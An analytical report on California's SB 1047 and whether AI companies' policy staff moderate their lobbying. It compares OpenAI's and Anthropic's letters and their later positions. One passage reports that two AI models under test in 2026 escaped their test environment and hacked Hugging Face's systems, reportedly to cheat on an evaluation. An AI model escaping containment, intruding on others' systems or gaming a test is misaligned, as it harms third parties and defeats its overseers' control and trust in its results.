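# Do AI companies' policy staff moderate corporate lobbying? The case of California's SB 1047

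## SB 1047, company policy staff, and what "moderating" would mean

Some policy staff at companies that develop advanced AI systems worry about the dangers of the technology and took the job partly hoping to push their employer's lobbying towards stronger safety rules. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they succeed, because most lobbying happens in private and companies seldom explain how they arrived at a position.

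The 2024 fight over California's Senate Bill 1047 is one of the better cases for studying whether AI companies' policy staff moderate lobbying. SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties and liability on the developers of the most expensive AI models. Both houses of the state legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, opposed the bill in a public letter. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, requested changes in another while lawmakers were still revising the bill. Readers can therefore compare each letter with the bill as it stood at the time, which is rarely possible with corporate lobbying. The letters are much less informative about who inside each company argued for what.

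### What the bill contained

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", those whose training both used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) took on the same duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million doing so. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

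Most of the bill's duties depended on its definition of "critical harm". This covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, as well as other harms of similar gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

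Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write and follow a safety and security protocol (SSP). The SSP had to set out the developer's precautions against critical harm, the tests it would run, and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Developers would have had to publish a redacted copy and give the Attorney General the full one on request. They would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the SSP contained.

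The shutdown duty required a developer to be able to halt training promptly and to stop every copy of the model under its control. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. This mattered to companies such as Meta, which releases models for others to download and modify.

Under the bill, the Attorney General could sue for civil penalties, damages and court orders. The penalty could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could seek these penalties only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. This limit was the most disputed of the late changes to the bill.

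The bill also protected whistleblowers. A developer could not stop employees from reporting concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even if the company had broken no law. Contractors, unpaid advisers on critical risks and corporate officers had the same protection.

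Earlier drafts of the bill would have created a regulator. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes a new state entity to oversee the development of these models. Developers would have sent their safety plans to this entity, the Frontier Model Division. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee proposed placing the Division under a Board of Frontier Models and letting it update the definition of a covered model from 2027. By the end of the summer, the bill no longer included the Division, but it kept the Board.

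### From introduction to veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The dates and votes below come from the legislative history reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The Assembly's floor vote is also in the California State Assembly's official *Assembly Journal* (2024).

| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill in the Senate |
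| 21 May | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 18 June and 2 July | Two Assembly policy committees approve it, 8–0 and 9–1 |
| 15 August | The Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it with amendments, 11–3 |
| 19 and 22 August | The Assembly amends the text |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes it, 48–16 |
| 29 August | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it |

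Wiener's office announced slightly different totals on the days of the final votes: 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29–9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

The mid-August amendments changed the bill more than any other step that summer. Nathan Calvin described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the three organisations that sponsored the bill. Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. Developers no longer risked a perjury charge over their safety certifications. The legal standard fell from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence law. The Attorney General could no longer seek civil penalties for poor precautions unless they had caused harm or created an imminent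 risk.

That last change greatly weakened, but did not end, pre-harm enforcement, which is the state's power to act against a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm has occurred. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* says the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened, but the final text kept injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, and did not subject them to the condition that limited the penalties. As Calvin pointed out, California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar would have been high. A few of the amendments made the bill stricter. Developers now had to publish their SSPs and audit reports in redacted form instead of only sending them to the Division, and the rules for auditors became binding.

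Opposition continued despite the concessions. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom on the day of the committee vote to urge a veto. In the Senate, votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, although Wiener had softened the bill by then.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. Newsom argued that a law based only on a model's cost and size could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill also ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, Newsom wrote, and so would hold a large model to strict standards even in its most basic uses. The governor agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and rejected the view that California had no role where national security was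 involved. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener replied that the criticisms were contradictory and would have been more welcome while there was still time to change the bill.

The August concessions dealt with enforcement, the regulator and the legal standard, but the governor's stated reason for the veto was the bill's scope. He named no company in his veto message. The veto therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI's opposition worked or that Anthropic's requests achieved nothing.

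SB 53, also by Wiener, became law exactly a year after the veto (LegiScan, *CA SB53*). It kept the requirements for published safety plans, incident reports (normally due within 15 days) and whistleblower protection, according to Anthropic's (2025) endorsement of the bill. Its fullest duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). It dropped the shutdown duty, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and independent audits. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the removal of audits among the cuts that answered opponents' concerns.

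### What policy staff do

"Policy staff" here means any company employee who works on public policy. The term covers two rather different jobs.

Governance researchers study what the rules should be. They might work out which training runs a computing threshold would cover, what a safety plan should contain, or how an auditor could check one. Their work appears in papers, in comments to government agencies and in the company's internal safety policies.

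Government affairs staff meet legislators and their aides, propose wording for amendments, write letters to committees and coordinate with trade associations. They are the company's lobbyists, whatever their job titles. At a small company one person may be both researcher and lobbyist, and ideas pass between the two groups. But a researcher who influences the company's voluntary safety practices may have no say in its letter to a legislative committee, and the lobbyist who writes that letter may be defending a position that somebody else chose.

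The employees the press named in August 2024 worked in government affairs. In *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), the Los Angeles Times quoted Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, calling SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix." It also reported that Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, had proposed the company's changes in a letter of 23 July.

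Companies rarely disclose who decides what such a letter says. In a large firm, government affairs staff usually draft a position, lawyers and the affected teams comment on it, and a senior executive approves it. The chief executive is likely to be involved if a bill could bring heavy liability or affect which products the company may release. Dempsey ran state policy, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, signed its letter, but a signer's rank is weak evidence of who made the decision or whether staff helped shape it.

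### Moderation as a causal claim

In this report, policy staff moderate a company's lobbying if they cause it to shift towards stronger safety rules. Their effect is the difference between the position the company took and the one it would have taken with other people in those jobs, but only the position it took can be observed.

A company with many safety-minded policy staff may well take safety-minded positions without the staff being the reason. Its founders may hold the same views and have hired people who share them. It may already do most of what a bill requires, so that the law would cost it little and its rivals more. The reverse can happen too. A company might fight a bill in public, and its staff might still have talked it out of fighting harder. In that case there would be moderation with nothing to show for it on paper. (The comparison is with other staff and not with empty desks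 because somebody would normally fill the job, a point on which the replaceability argument for and against taking such jobs depends.)

People who argue about whether a company's lobbying was moderate often misunderstand each other because they compare it with different things. Three common baselines are the bill as drafted, the positions of other companies, and what the same company would have said with other staff.

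Suppose a bill gives a regulator four enforcement powers. A company asks the legislature to remove two of them, the legislature agrees, and the company then supports the bill. Compared with the original draft, the company weakened the bill. If every other large developer opposed the bill outright, the company was also the most favourable to regulation in its industry. Whether its policy staff moderated its lobbying depends on what the company would have done with different staff. They moderated it if the company would otherwise have opposed the bill, and made it worse if the company would otherwise have backed all four powers. If the company would have made the same request anyway, its staff made no difference, even if the request looks reasonable.

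A defender of the company might add that a weaker law is better than none. Whether that justifies the changes depends on their effect on the bill's chances of passing. If the four powers are equally valuable, giving up two of them is worthwhile only if it at least doubles the chance that the bill becomes law. An increase from 30 to 70 percent would be enough, but an increase from 50 to 70 percent would not. Nobody in Sacramento had such numbers in August 2024, though Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the changes might make SB 1047 more likely to pass.

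The August amendments drew the same kind of disagreement. Brookings judged that the enforcement change, which it says Anthropic requested, significantly weakened the bill's protection. Calvin wrote that the narrower version still protected public safety, but as an advocate for a sponsor trying to pass the bill, Calvin had reason to play down the loss. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who opposed the bill before and after the amendments, thought they were "more about optics than substance" and served mainly to appease a couple of leading companies. These are assessments of the bill, and they don't directly show what Anthropic would have asked for with different policy staff.

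Each baseline requires different evidence. Comparison with the bill as drafted is the easiest because it needs only the bill's successive versions and the company's letters. The main difficulty is timing. Researchers must compare each request with the version that was current when the company made it, and an amendment that follows a request may have had other causes.

Comparison with other companies requires their letters, their public statements and the lists of supporters and opponents that California's committees publish with their analyses. But companies differ in more than their staff. McKinley's stated worry was the effect on open-source development. Meta had a business reason to worry about this that Anthropic did not share, because Anthropic does not release its models for others to download. A difference between the two companies' positions may therefore reflect their businesses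 rather than the influence of their policy staff.

The third baseline requires evidence beyond letters, such as early drafts that staff changed, dated internal memos, or accounts from several people who were present and had no shared interest in the story. A shift in a company's position soon after a policy team arrived or left would also be some evidence, provided nothing else important changed at the same time. A case in which staff argued for a stronger position and lost would help too, because it would show a limit to their influence. Such evidence seldom becomes public while the people involved still work at the company, and former employees who speak often have a reputation or a cause to defend.

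## OpenAI's opposition letter and the former employees' answer

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Senator Wiener dated 21 August 2024 and signed by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon sent copies to Governor Newsom and to the members of the Assembly, who would vote on the bill a week later. The next day, two former employees wrote to the governor and the legislature's leaders to rebut OpenAI's letter. One of them had been on OpenAI's policy staff, so the exchange is evidence of what such staff can do, though weaker evidence than it first appears.

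### The case for leaving regulation to Washington

OpenAI (2024) argued mainly that the federal government should regulate the most capable AI models. Kwon wrote that separate state laws would create a patchwork, while federal rules would encourage innovation and help the United States lead on global standards.

Kwon's most specific objections concerned national security. SB 1047 dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks through the SSPs, and gave enforcement and compliance roles to the Attorney General and a Board of Frontier Models. Kwon thought these risks belonged with federal bodies with the necessary expertise, such as the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the US AI Safety Institute, a government centre for testing AI models. He thought states would spread expertise too thinly if they competed with these bodies for the few qualified people.

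This is a better argument against state testing of AI models than against SB 1047. The bill left planning, testing and the hiring of auditors to developers. The Attorney General would have needed enough expertise to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, but California would not have had to test whether models could help build weapons. The concern about scarce staff was also somewhat weaker by 21 August, because Wiener had dropped the Frontier Model Division from the bill.

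Kwon also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He did not estimate how many might leave, and relied instead on members of Congress who opposed the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, was one of them, and she saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California.

Finally, Kwon pointed to existing federal efforts, including President Biden's executive order on AI, voluntary commitments that OpenAI and other companies had made to the White House, and three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. One bill would have given the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, and the others dealt with access to research resources and AI education. As Kwon described them, none of the bills would have required a developer to take precautions before releasing a dangerous model.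 Kwon asked California to leave the matter to Congress, but he did not propose a binding federal rule to replace SB 1047.

Kwon did not ask for an amendment in the letter either. It came six days after the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the softened bill, and he seems to have worked from the new text, since he named the Board of Frontier Models but not the discarded Division. He also thanked Wiener's staff for several months of engagement, so OpenAI had opportunities to ask for changes and may have done so in private. But no amendment could have met the objection in the letter, which was to any state law on the subject.

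### Did OpenAI criticise any provision?

Senator Scott Wiener replied the same day, in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) opened with that line.

Wiener's claim is accurate about the bill's duties but not about its enforcement. Kwon named the SSPs and enforcement by the Attorney General and the Board, and he objected to a state having these powers, not to what developers would have to do. He did not write that SSPs were a bad idea, that the shutdown duty was unworkable, that audits would cost too much or that the penalties were too high.

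He went too far in concluding that OpenAI appeared to accept the core duties as "reasonable and implementable". Kwon had written only that the company supported the intent behind some of the provisions, which committed it to very little. A company that wants to defeat a bill outright doesn't need to object to individual clauses, and it may prefer not to, because lawmakers can amend the bill to address specific objections.

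Wiener had better answers to the letter's arguments. He agreed that Congress would ideally act, but doubted that it would. He noted that Californians would have had no data privacy law if the state had waited for Congress. On national security, he cited endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence. He pointed out that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. This answers the threat to incorporate elsewhere, but not Lofgren's other worry, that companies might withhold models from Californians.

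Even Newsom's veto message, as noted earlier, rejected the national security argument.

### The former employees' letter

William Saunders, formerly on OpenAI's technical staff, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly on its policy staff, wrote in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) that they had joined the company to help make its systems safe. They resigned because they had lost trust that it would develop AI "safely, honestly, and responsibly", so its lobbying left them "disappointed but not surprised".

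They wrote that they had lost trust in OpenAI partly because it had pressed them to sign away their right to criticise it or lose millions of dollars in equity. They said it had also released GPT-4 in India in breach of its own safety procedures, suffered a major security breach, and fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. These incidents weaken Kwon's argument, because he had offered the company's voluntary commitments as evidence that existing efforts were working, and that evidence depends on the company's willingness to keep them. The incidents don't show whether a state or the federal government should regulate AI.

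In answer to OpenAI's arguments, Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that existing and proposed federal measures were inadequate because they did not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They added that California could not wait for Congress, where leaders had said they would not pass meaningful AI regulation, and that if Congress did act later, its law could override California's. This last point is a strong reply to the claim that a state law would interfere with a national one, but it does not address the patchwork of state laws that might develop in the meantime.

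Their third answer was that OpenAI had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements, in commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. SB 1047 would mainly have made companies show the public that they were keeping those commitments, and held them accountable if they weren't. They wrote that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once "actual regulation" was on the table.

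The charge of inconsistency is serious but not conclusive. A company can sincerely follow a safety practice and still not want a court to judge how well it does so, particularly when penalties run to tens of millions of dollars and the practice may need to change quickly. But Kwon did not make that argument or object to penalties or liability in his letter, so his former colleagues could conclude that OpenAI wanted to keep the commitments optional.

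Lastly, Saunders and Kokotajlo called the predicted exodus from California "contrived". OpenAI had threatened to leave Europe over the European Union's AI Act but stayed. That one case does not prove Kwon's prediction wrong, but he offered even less evidence for it.

The former employees contrasted OpenAI's conduct with that of Anthropic, which had raised specific concerns, asked for changes and then judged the amended bill probably beneficial. They disagreed with some of those changes, but their objection to OpenAI was that it had given lawmakers nothing to negotiate over.

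### What Kokotajlo's dissent is evidence of

The former employees' letter gives Kokotajlo's position only as "Member of Policy Staff", a title that would fit a researcher or a lobbyist. The New York Times described him in June 2024 as a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, so he had left at least two months before Kwon signed OpenAI's letter. Nothing suggests that he ever dealt with legislators for the company.

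His case does show that the policy staff included someone who strongly favoured a bill that OpenAI tried to defeat. Outsiders might otherwise assume that people in such jobs share their employer's view. It also shows that a former employee can call the company's arguments fearmongering in a letter to the governor, which a current employee usually can't do.

The exchange does not show that Kokotajlo tried to change OpenAI's lobbying and failed. He and Saunders wrote that they resigned over the company's approach to safety, but their letter does not describe any internal discussions about SB 1047. The exchange is even weaker evidence about the employees who stayed. They may have agreed with Kwon, argued against his letter and lost, or softened it, perhaps by adding the lines that praise the bill's goals.

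Open letters are also a skewed sample of employees' views, because the people who write them have mostly given up on the company. Anyone who thought they were making progress inside would have had good reason to stay and keep quiet about it, so public dissent will tend to make policy staff look less influential than they are. But staff who stay quiet could just as easily have no influence.

### OpenAI's lobbying in 2025

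In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for preemption, a federal override of state laws on the same subject. Under the proposal, companies that voluntarily let the AI Safety Institute review their models could be protected from state rules on frontier model security, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025). Chris Lehane, who led OpenAI's global affairs team, said part of the incentive should be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff".

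In 2024, Kwon had told California that binding rules should come from the federal government. OpenAI was now proposing that voluntary cooperation with the federal government replace state rules. This lends some support to the suspicion that OpenAI had not made its 2024 argument in good faith, although Lehane also claimed that federal reviews would be far better than anything a state could do.

The company took a similar approach while California was considering SB 53. In the letter *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state requirements once they had signed the EU's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the code and had committed to working with the agency, so it would have qualified almost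 immediately. Lehane also asked for small developers to be exempt. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) compared the danger of overregulation to the effect of California's environmental review law on housing.

Unlike Kwon's letter, this one contained a request that the state could have granted. But granting it would have weakened the law considerably, because a developer could then have complied by signing a document elsewhere. Calvin, by then general counsel of the small nonprofit Encode, argued that doing so could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from key requirements.

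Calvin also accused OpenAI of intimidation, Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy had served Calvin at home with a subpoena for his private communications about SB 53. Calvin believed that OpenAI was using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to go after its critics. Kwon replied that Encode had backed Musk in the case, that Encode's funding was not fully disclosed, and that subpoenas were a normal way to gather information.

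The dispute made a disagreement inside OpenAI public. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great", and that saying so might put his whole career at risk. He added that there were many productive ways to engage with a bill like SB 53. TechCrunch reported the same month that a prominent AI safety figure, whom it did not name, saw a growing split between OpenAI's government affairs team and its research organisation.

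Achiam's post is the better evidence of the two, because he put his name to it and worked at OpenAI at the time. It shows that a senior employee disliked the company's tactics and thought it risky to say so. But as far as his title shows, he was not on the policy staff, and he wrote after Newsom had signed SB 53, too late to affect OpenAI's lobbying on it. If he had objected privately before then, either the company ignored him or the result would have been worse without him.

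### The turn towards state laws

By the summer of 2026 OpenAI was supporting state safety laws. On 2 June it published a plan for federal legislation that, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, would build on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) called the strategy "reverse federalism", in which states would pass matching laws until these amounted to a national standard that Congress could then adopt.

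Lehane wanted the laws to require published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents and, going beyond SB 53, independent audits. He also wanted limits on what states could do, and warned them against "mission creep" into national security or highly technical reviews, a narrower version of Kwon's 2024 argument. OpenAI now accepted that a state could make frontier developers publish safety plans and report to the state, but still wanted federal agencies to test the models.

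In July, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI disclosed the attack, though SB 53 did not require it to. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported Wiener's view that it had been a mistake to replace SB 1047 with a law that left this gap.

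On 21 August 2026, two years to the day after Kwon's letter, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The request closely fits the Hugging Face attack.

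In September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and endorsed four more California bills. They covered independent safety assessors, standards for AI auditors, protection for young chatbot users and screening of synthetic DNA orders. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsements could influence only Newsom's decision whether to sign them. Lehane also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported". That description omits the company's lobbying against the bill in 2025, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

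Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a combined $50 million to two super PAC networks, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, according to Mission Local. One of them, Leading the Future, campaigns against state AI rules. It spent $6 million through an affiliate to oppose Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, in a congressional primary that he narrowly lost.

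OpenAI said in June that it did not direct Leading the Future or know about its operations. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, found this hard to reconcile with Wall Street Journal reporting about Lehane. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* noted that the money was Brockman's, not the company's. Still, a company's president is likely to have more say over its lobbying than a policy researcher.

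Some of Brockman's employees gave money to the other side. Sixteen donated a total of $86,000 to Bores, and 17 gave $93,000 to Wiener's campaign for Congress. Other employees gave larger sums to groups that backed Bores. These donations are good evidence that people at OpenAI disagreed with its president about regulation, but no evidence that anyone changed the company's position, because the donors were acting as private citizens.

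### Why the position changed

Lehane wrote that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the four California bills in the past, but had reconsidered after a recent jump in AI capabilities. He also cited an essay in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution". This is the closest the public record comes to showing that researchers' views affected the company's lobbying. But Pachocki is one of OpenAI's most senior leaders, and Lehane may have quoted the essay to support a decision the company had already made.

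The Hugging Face attack almost certainly explains the content of the August request, but it can't explain OpenAI's support for state laws, which the company had announced weeks earlier. Political pressure better explains that change. Congress had repeatedly failed to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, as Gizmodo noted, and large states were passing laws anyway. A company that can't prevent state regulation has an interest in helping to write it and in keeping the laws alike. The pressure increased after the attack, when Wiener, Bores and an Illinois legislator, Daniel Didech, called on AI companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up.

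OpenAI also had commercial reasons to ask for stricter rules. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), and Lehane argued that people would not adopt a technology they didn't trust. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposed monitoring rules could create a "moat" around established developers, because newer ones would struggle to pay for compliance. OpenAI had already paid much of that cost. Kimura added that the rules might still be necessary.

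Changes in the policy staff explain less of the shift. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) describes three people OpenAI hired in September 2026 to work on state policy. Jessica Schumer had led Amazon's public policy work in New York, Caulder Harvill-Childs had managed public policy at Meta, and Thomas MacLellan had spent two decades in cybersecurity and public policy. They arrived after the shift, so they can't have caused it. Their backgrounds suggest that OpenAI wanted political and technical experience, although people with such careers may also care about AI risk.

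Ann O'Leary is a more plausible candidate. She joined as vice president of global policy in January 2026, a few months before the new strategy became public. Forlini (2026) reported in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that she worked with the people who wrote a California chatbot law that OpenAI ended up supporting. She therefore took part in the new strategy, but it is unknown whether she helped bring it about or was hired to carry it out.

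Lehane led the company's lobbying throughout, which is the strongest reason to doubt that new staff caused the change. He asked for preemption in March 2025 and endorsed the state bills in September 2026. Either his views or the company's interests changed, and the failed moratorium, the new state laws and the attack would be enough to explain either change. Those events may also have made it easier for employees who had wanted stronger rules all along to win the argument. If so, they had some influence, but only when the company already had other reasons to change its position.

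## Anthropic's "support if amended" letter and its later lobbying

On 23 July 2024, a month before OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Anthropic sent Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, a letter detailing the changes it wanted to the bill (Anthropic, 2024). Its heading was "support if amended", the formal label in California lobbying for an organisation that would support a bill only if stated changes were made. Hank Dempsey, the company's state and local policy lead, signed it.

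### The "safety core" and the case for deterrence

Dempsey wrote that some regulation was necessary because companies did not have enough incentive to manage catastrophic risks on their own. He wanted to keep what he called the bill's "safety core", the idea that developers should have a plan like a safety and security protocol (SSP), be honest with the public about it, and have a reason to make it work. Anthropic already had such a plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and considered it a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train a covered model.

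Dempsey objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred, arguing that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spent months writing the company's own policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A new state agency with no experience of building these models might well require the wrong things.

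Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each developer would decide what to put in its safety and security protocol (SSP). If a defect in the SSP materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Dempsey argued that courts don't blame a laptop's manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned on it, because the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented it, but that an AI developer should have a duty to try to prevent such misuse because it can train its model to refuse to help.

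However, liability is a weak deterrent for harms this large. A company can't pay more than it owns, so beyond a certain size a bigger disaster costs it nothing extra. Liability also does little to deter developers who think the risk is imaginary. Dempsey presented this as an advantage, since sceptics could decline "at their own peril" to guard against dangers they didn't believe in, but other people would have borne most of the risk.

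### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

The table lists the main requests. Its last column is based on the bill's final text and a second letter from Anthropic (2024), which Amodei sent to Governor Newsom on 21 August.

| Request | Effect on the bill | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored SSPs, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | The state could not punish a developer for a weak SSP before a disaster was imminent | Partly: penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions remained |
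| Make the quality of the SSP a factor in liability after a catastrophe | Developers with poor SSPs would be more likely to have to pay | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | No dedicated regulator would write safety standards | Partly: the Division went, but another agency received some of its powers |
| Delete identity checks on large cloud computing customers | Cloud providers would have no new state duty to find out who was buying | No |
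| Protect only employees who report false statements about an SSP or failures to follow it | Contractors, and employees reporting other dangers, would lose the bill's protection | No |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents | The state would learn of incidents later | No |

Dempsey also asked for several smaller changes. Wiener accepted the one that removed the threat of perjury charges. Another would have changed the legal remedy for a dangerous model from deleting it to keeping a few copies under high security.

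Most of the requests would have weakened the bill, but Anthropic did not ask for every concession Wiener made. Dempsey's proposal would have let the state act against a developer that failed to publish or follow its SSP, even before any harm occurred. The August amendments ruled out penalties in most such cases, so they weakened the bill more on this point than Anthropic had asked.

Anthropic committed to supporting the bill only if the legislature made all of the changes. If it made only some of them, Dempsey wrote, the company "may or may not support the bill". This was a strong bargaining position because it gave lawmakers a reason to accept every change and did not oblige Anthropic to support the bill if they accepted only some.

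### Why Amodei's letter was not an endorsement

Anthropic got roughly half of what it asked for. Amodei told Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he added that the company was not certain of this.

In his letter to Newsom, Amodei listed the bill's pros and cons to help inform the governor's decision, and set out principles that California could use whether or not SB 1047 became law. He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, although Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported the letter as support. Anthropic had not received all the amendments it requested, so it had no commitment to support the bill.

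Amodei's remaining doubts were mostly about enforcement. He called the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach", and worried that binding rules for auditors could bring back the prescriptive regulation that Anthropic had objected to in July. He thought the burdens were manageable if the state used its powers judiciously. The governor could have found reasons in the letter either to sign the bill or to veto it.

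The letter was still much more favourable to the bill than the one Jason Kwon sent for OpenAI on the same day. Amodei agreed with Kwon that federal regulation might be best in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time. He expected models to be open to serious misuse in as little as one to three years.

### A passable bill or a weaker one?

One reading of the two letters is that Anthropic made a doomed bill passable. Dempsey gave this as one aim in July, writing that cutting the bill down to its safety core "could broaden support for it". People who defend Anthropic this way are usually comparing it with other companies, and it does compare well with OpenAI, which rejected the bill outright.

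There is little evidence, though, that the changes improved the bill's chances. The Senate had passed a stricter version almost unanimously in May, so the main obstacle was probably the governor rather than the legislature. Anthropic's requests did not address his objection that the bill ignored smaller models. One request might even have made matters worse, because Dempsey wanted the state to be able to raise the thresholds for covered models but not lower them.

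The other reading is that Anthropic helped strip the bill of its strongest powers. This criticism compares the outcome with the bill as drafted, and by that measure it is largely right. The Frontier Model Division and the penalties for poor precautions before any harm occurred were the parts that would have let the state make a careless developer change course early. Anthropic asked for the division to be removed and those penalties to be sharply reduced. Others also opposed both provisions, so Wiener might have given them up anyway.

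### From SB 53 to Massachusetts

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. SB 53 gave developers 15 days to report incidents, the period Dempsey had requested.

Anthropic had moved towards stronger rules on other points. In 2024 it had wanted whistleblower protection only for reports about SSPs, but it now welcomed protection for employees who reported substantial dangers to the public. It had objected to a regulator with wide discretion, but it now wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. It also wanted developers to disclose more about their tests. It suggested these last two changes as later improvements, not as conditions of its support.

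Anthropic probably gave up little by endorsing SB 53. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener described the bill as writing developers' voluntary commitments into law, and Anthropic noted that it already did most of what the bill required. A legal duty would also stop competitors from gaining an advantage by dropping those practices. Safety-minded staff would have recommended an endorsement, but so would anyone considering only the company's commercial interests.

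In an October 2026 post, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 and was "not the limiting factor" in the result. In December he added that the company had prepared a tougher draft, which became one of the inputs to the bill. If that draft became public, it would be much better evidence than the endorsement, because it would show what Anthropic wanted before the bargaining started.

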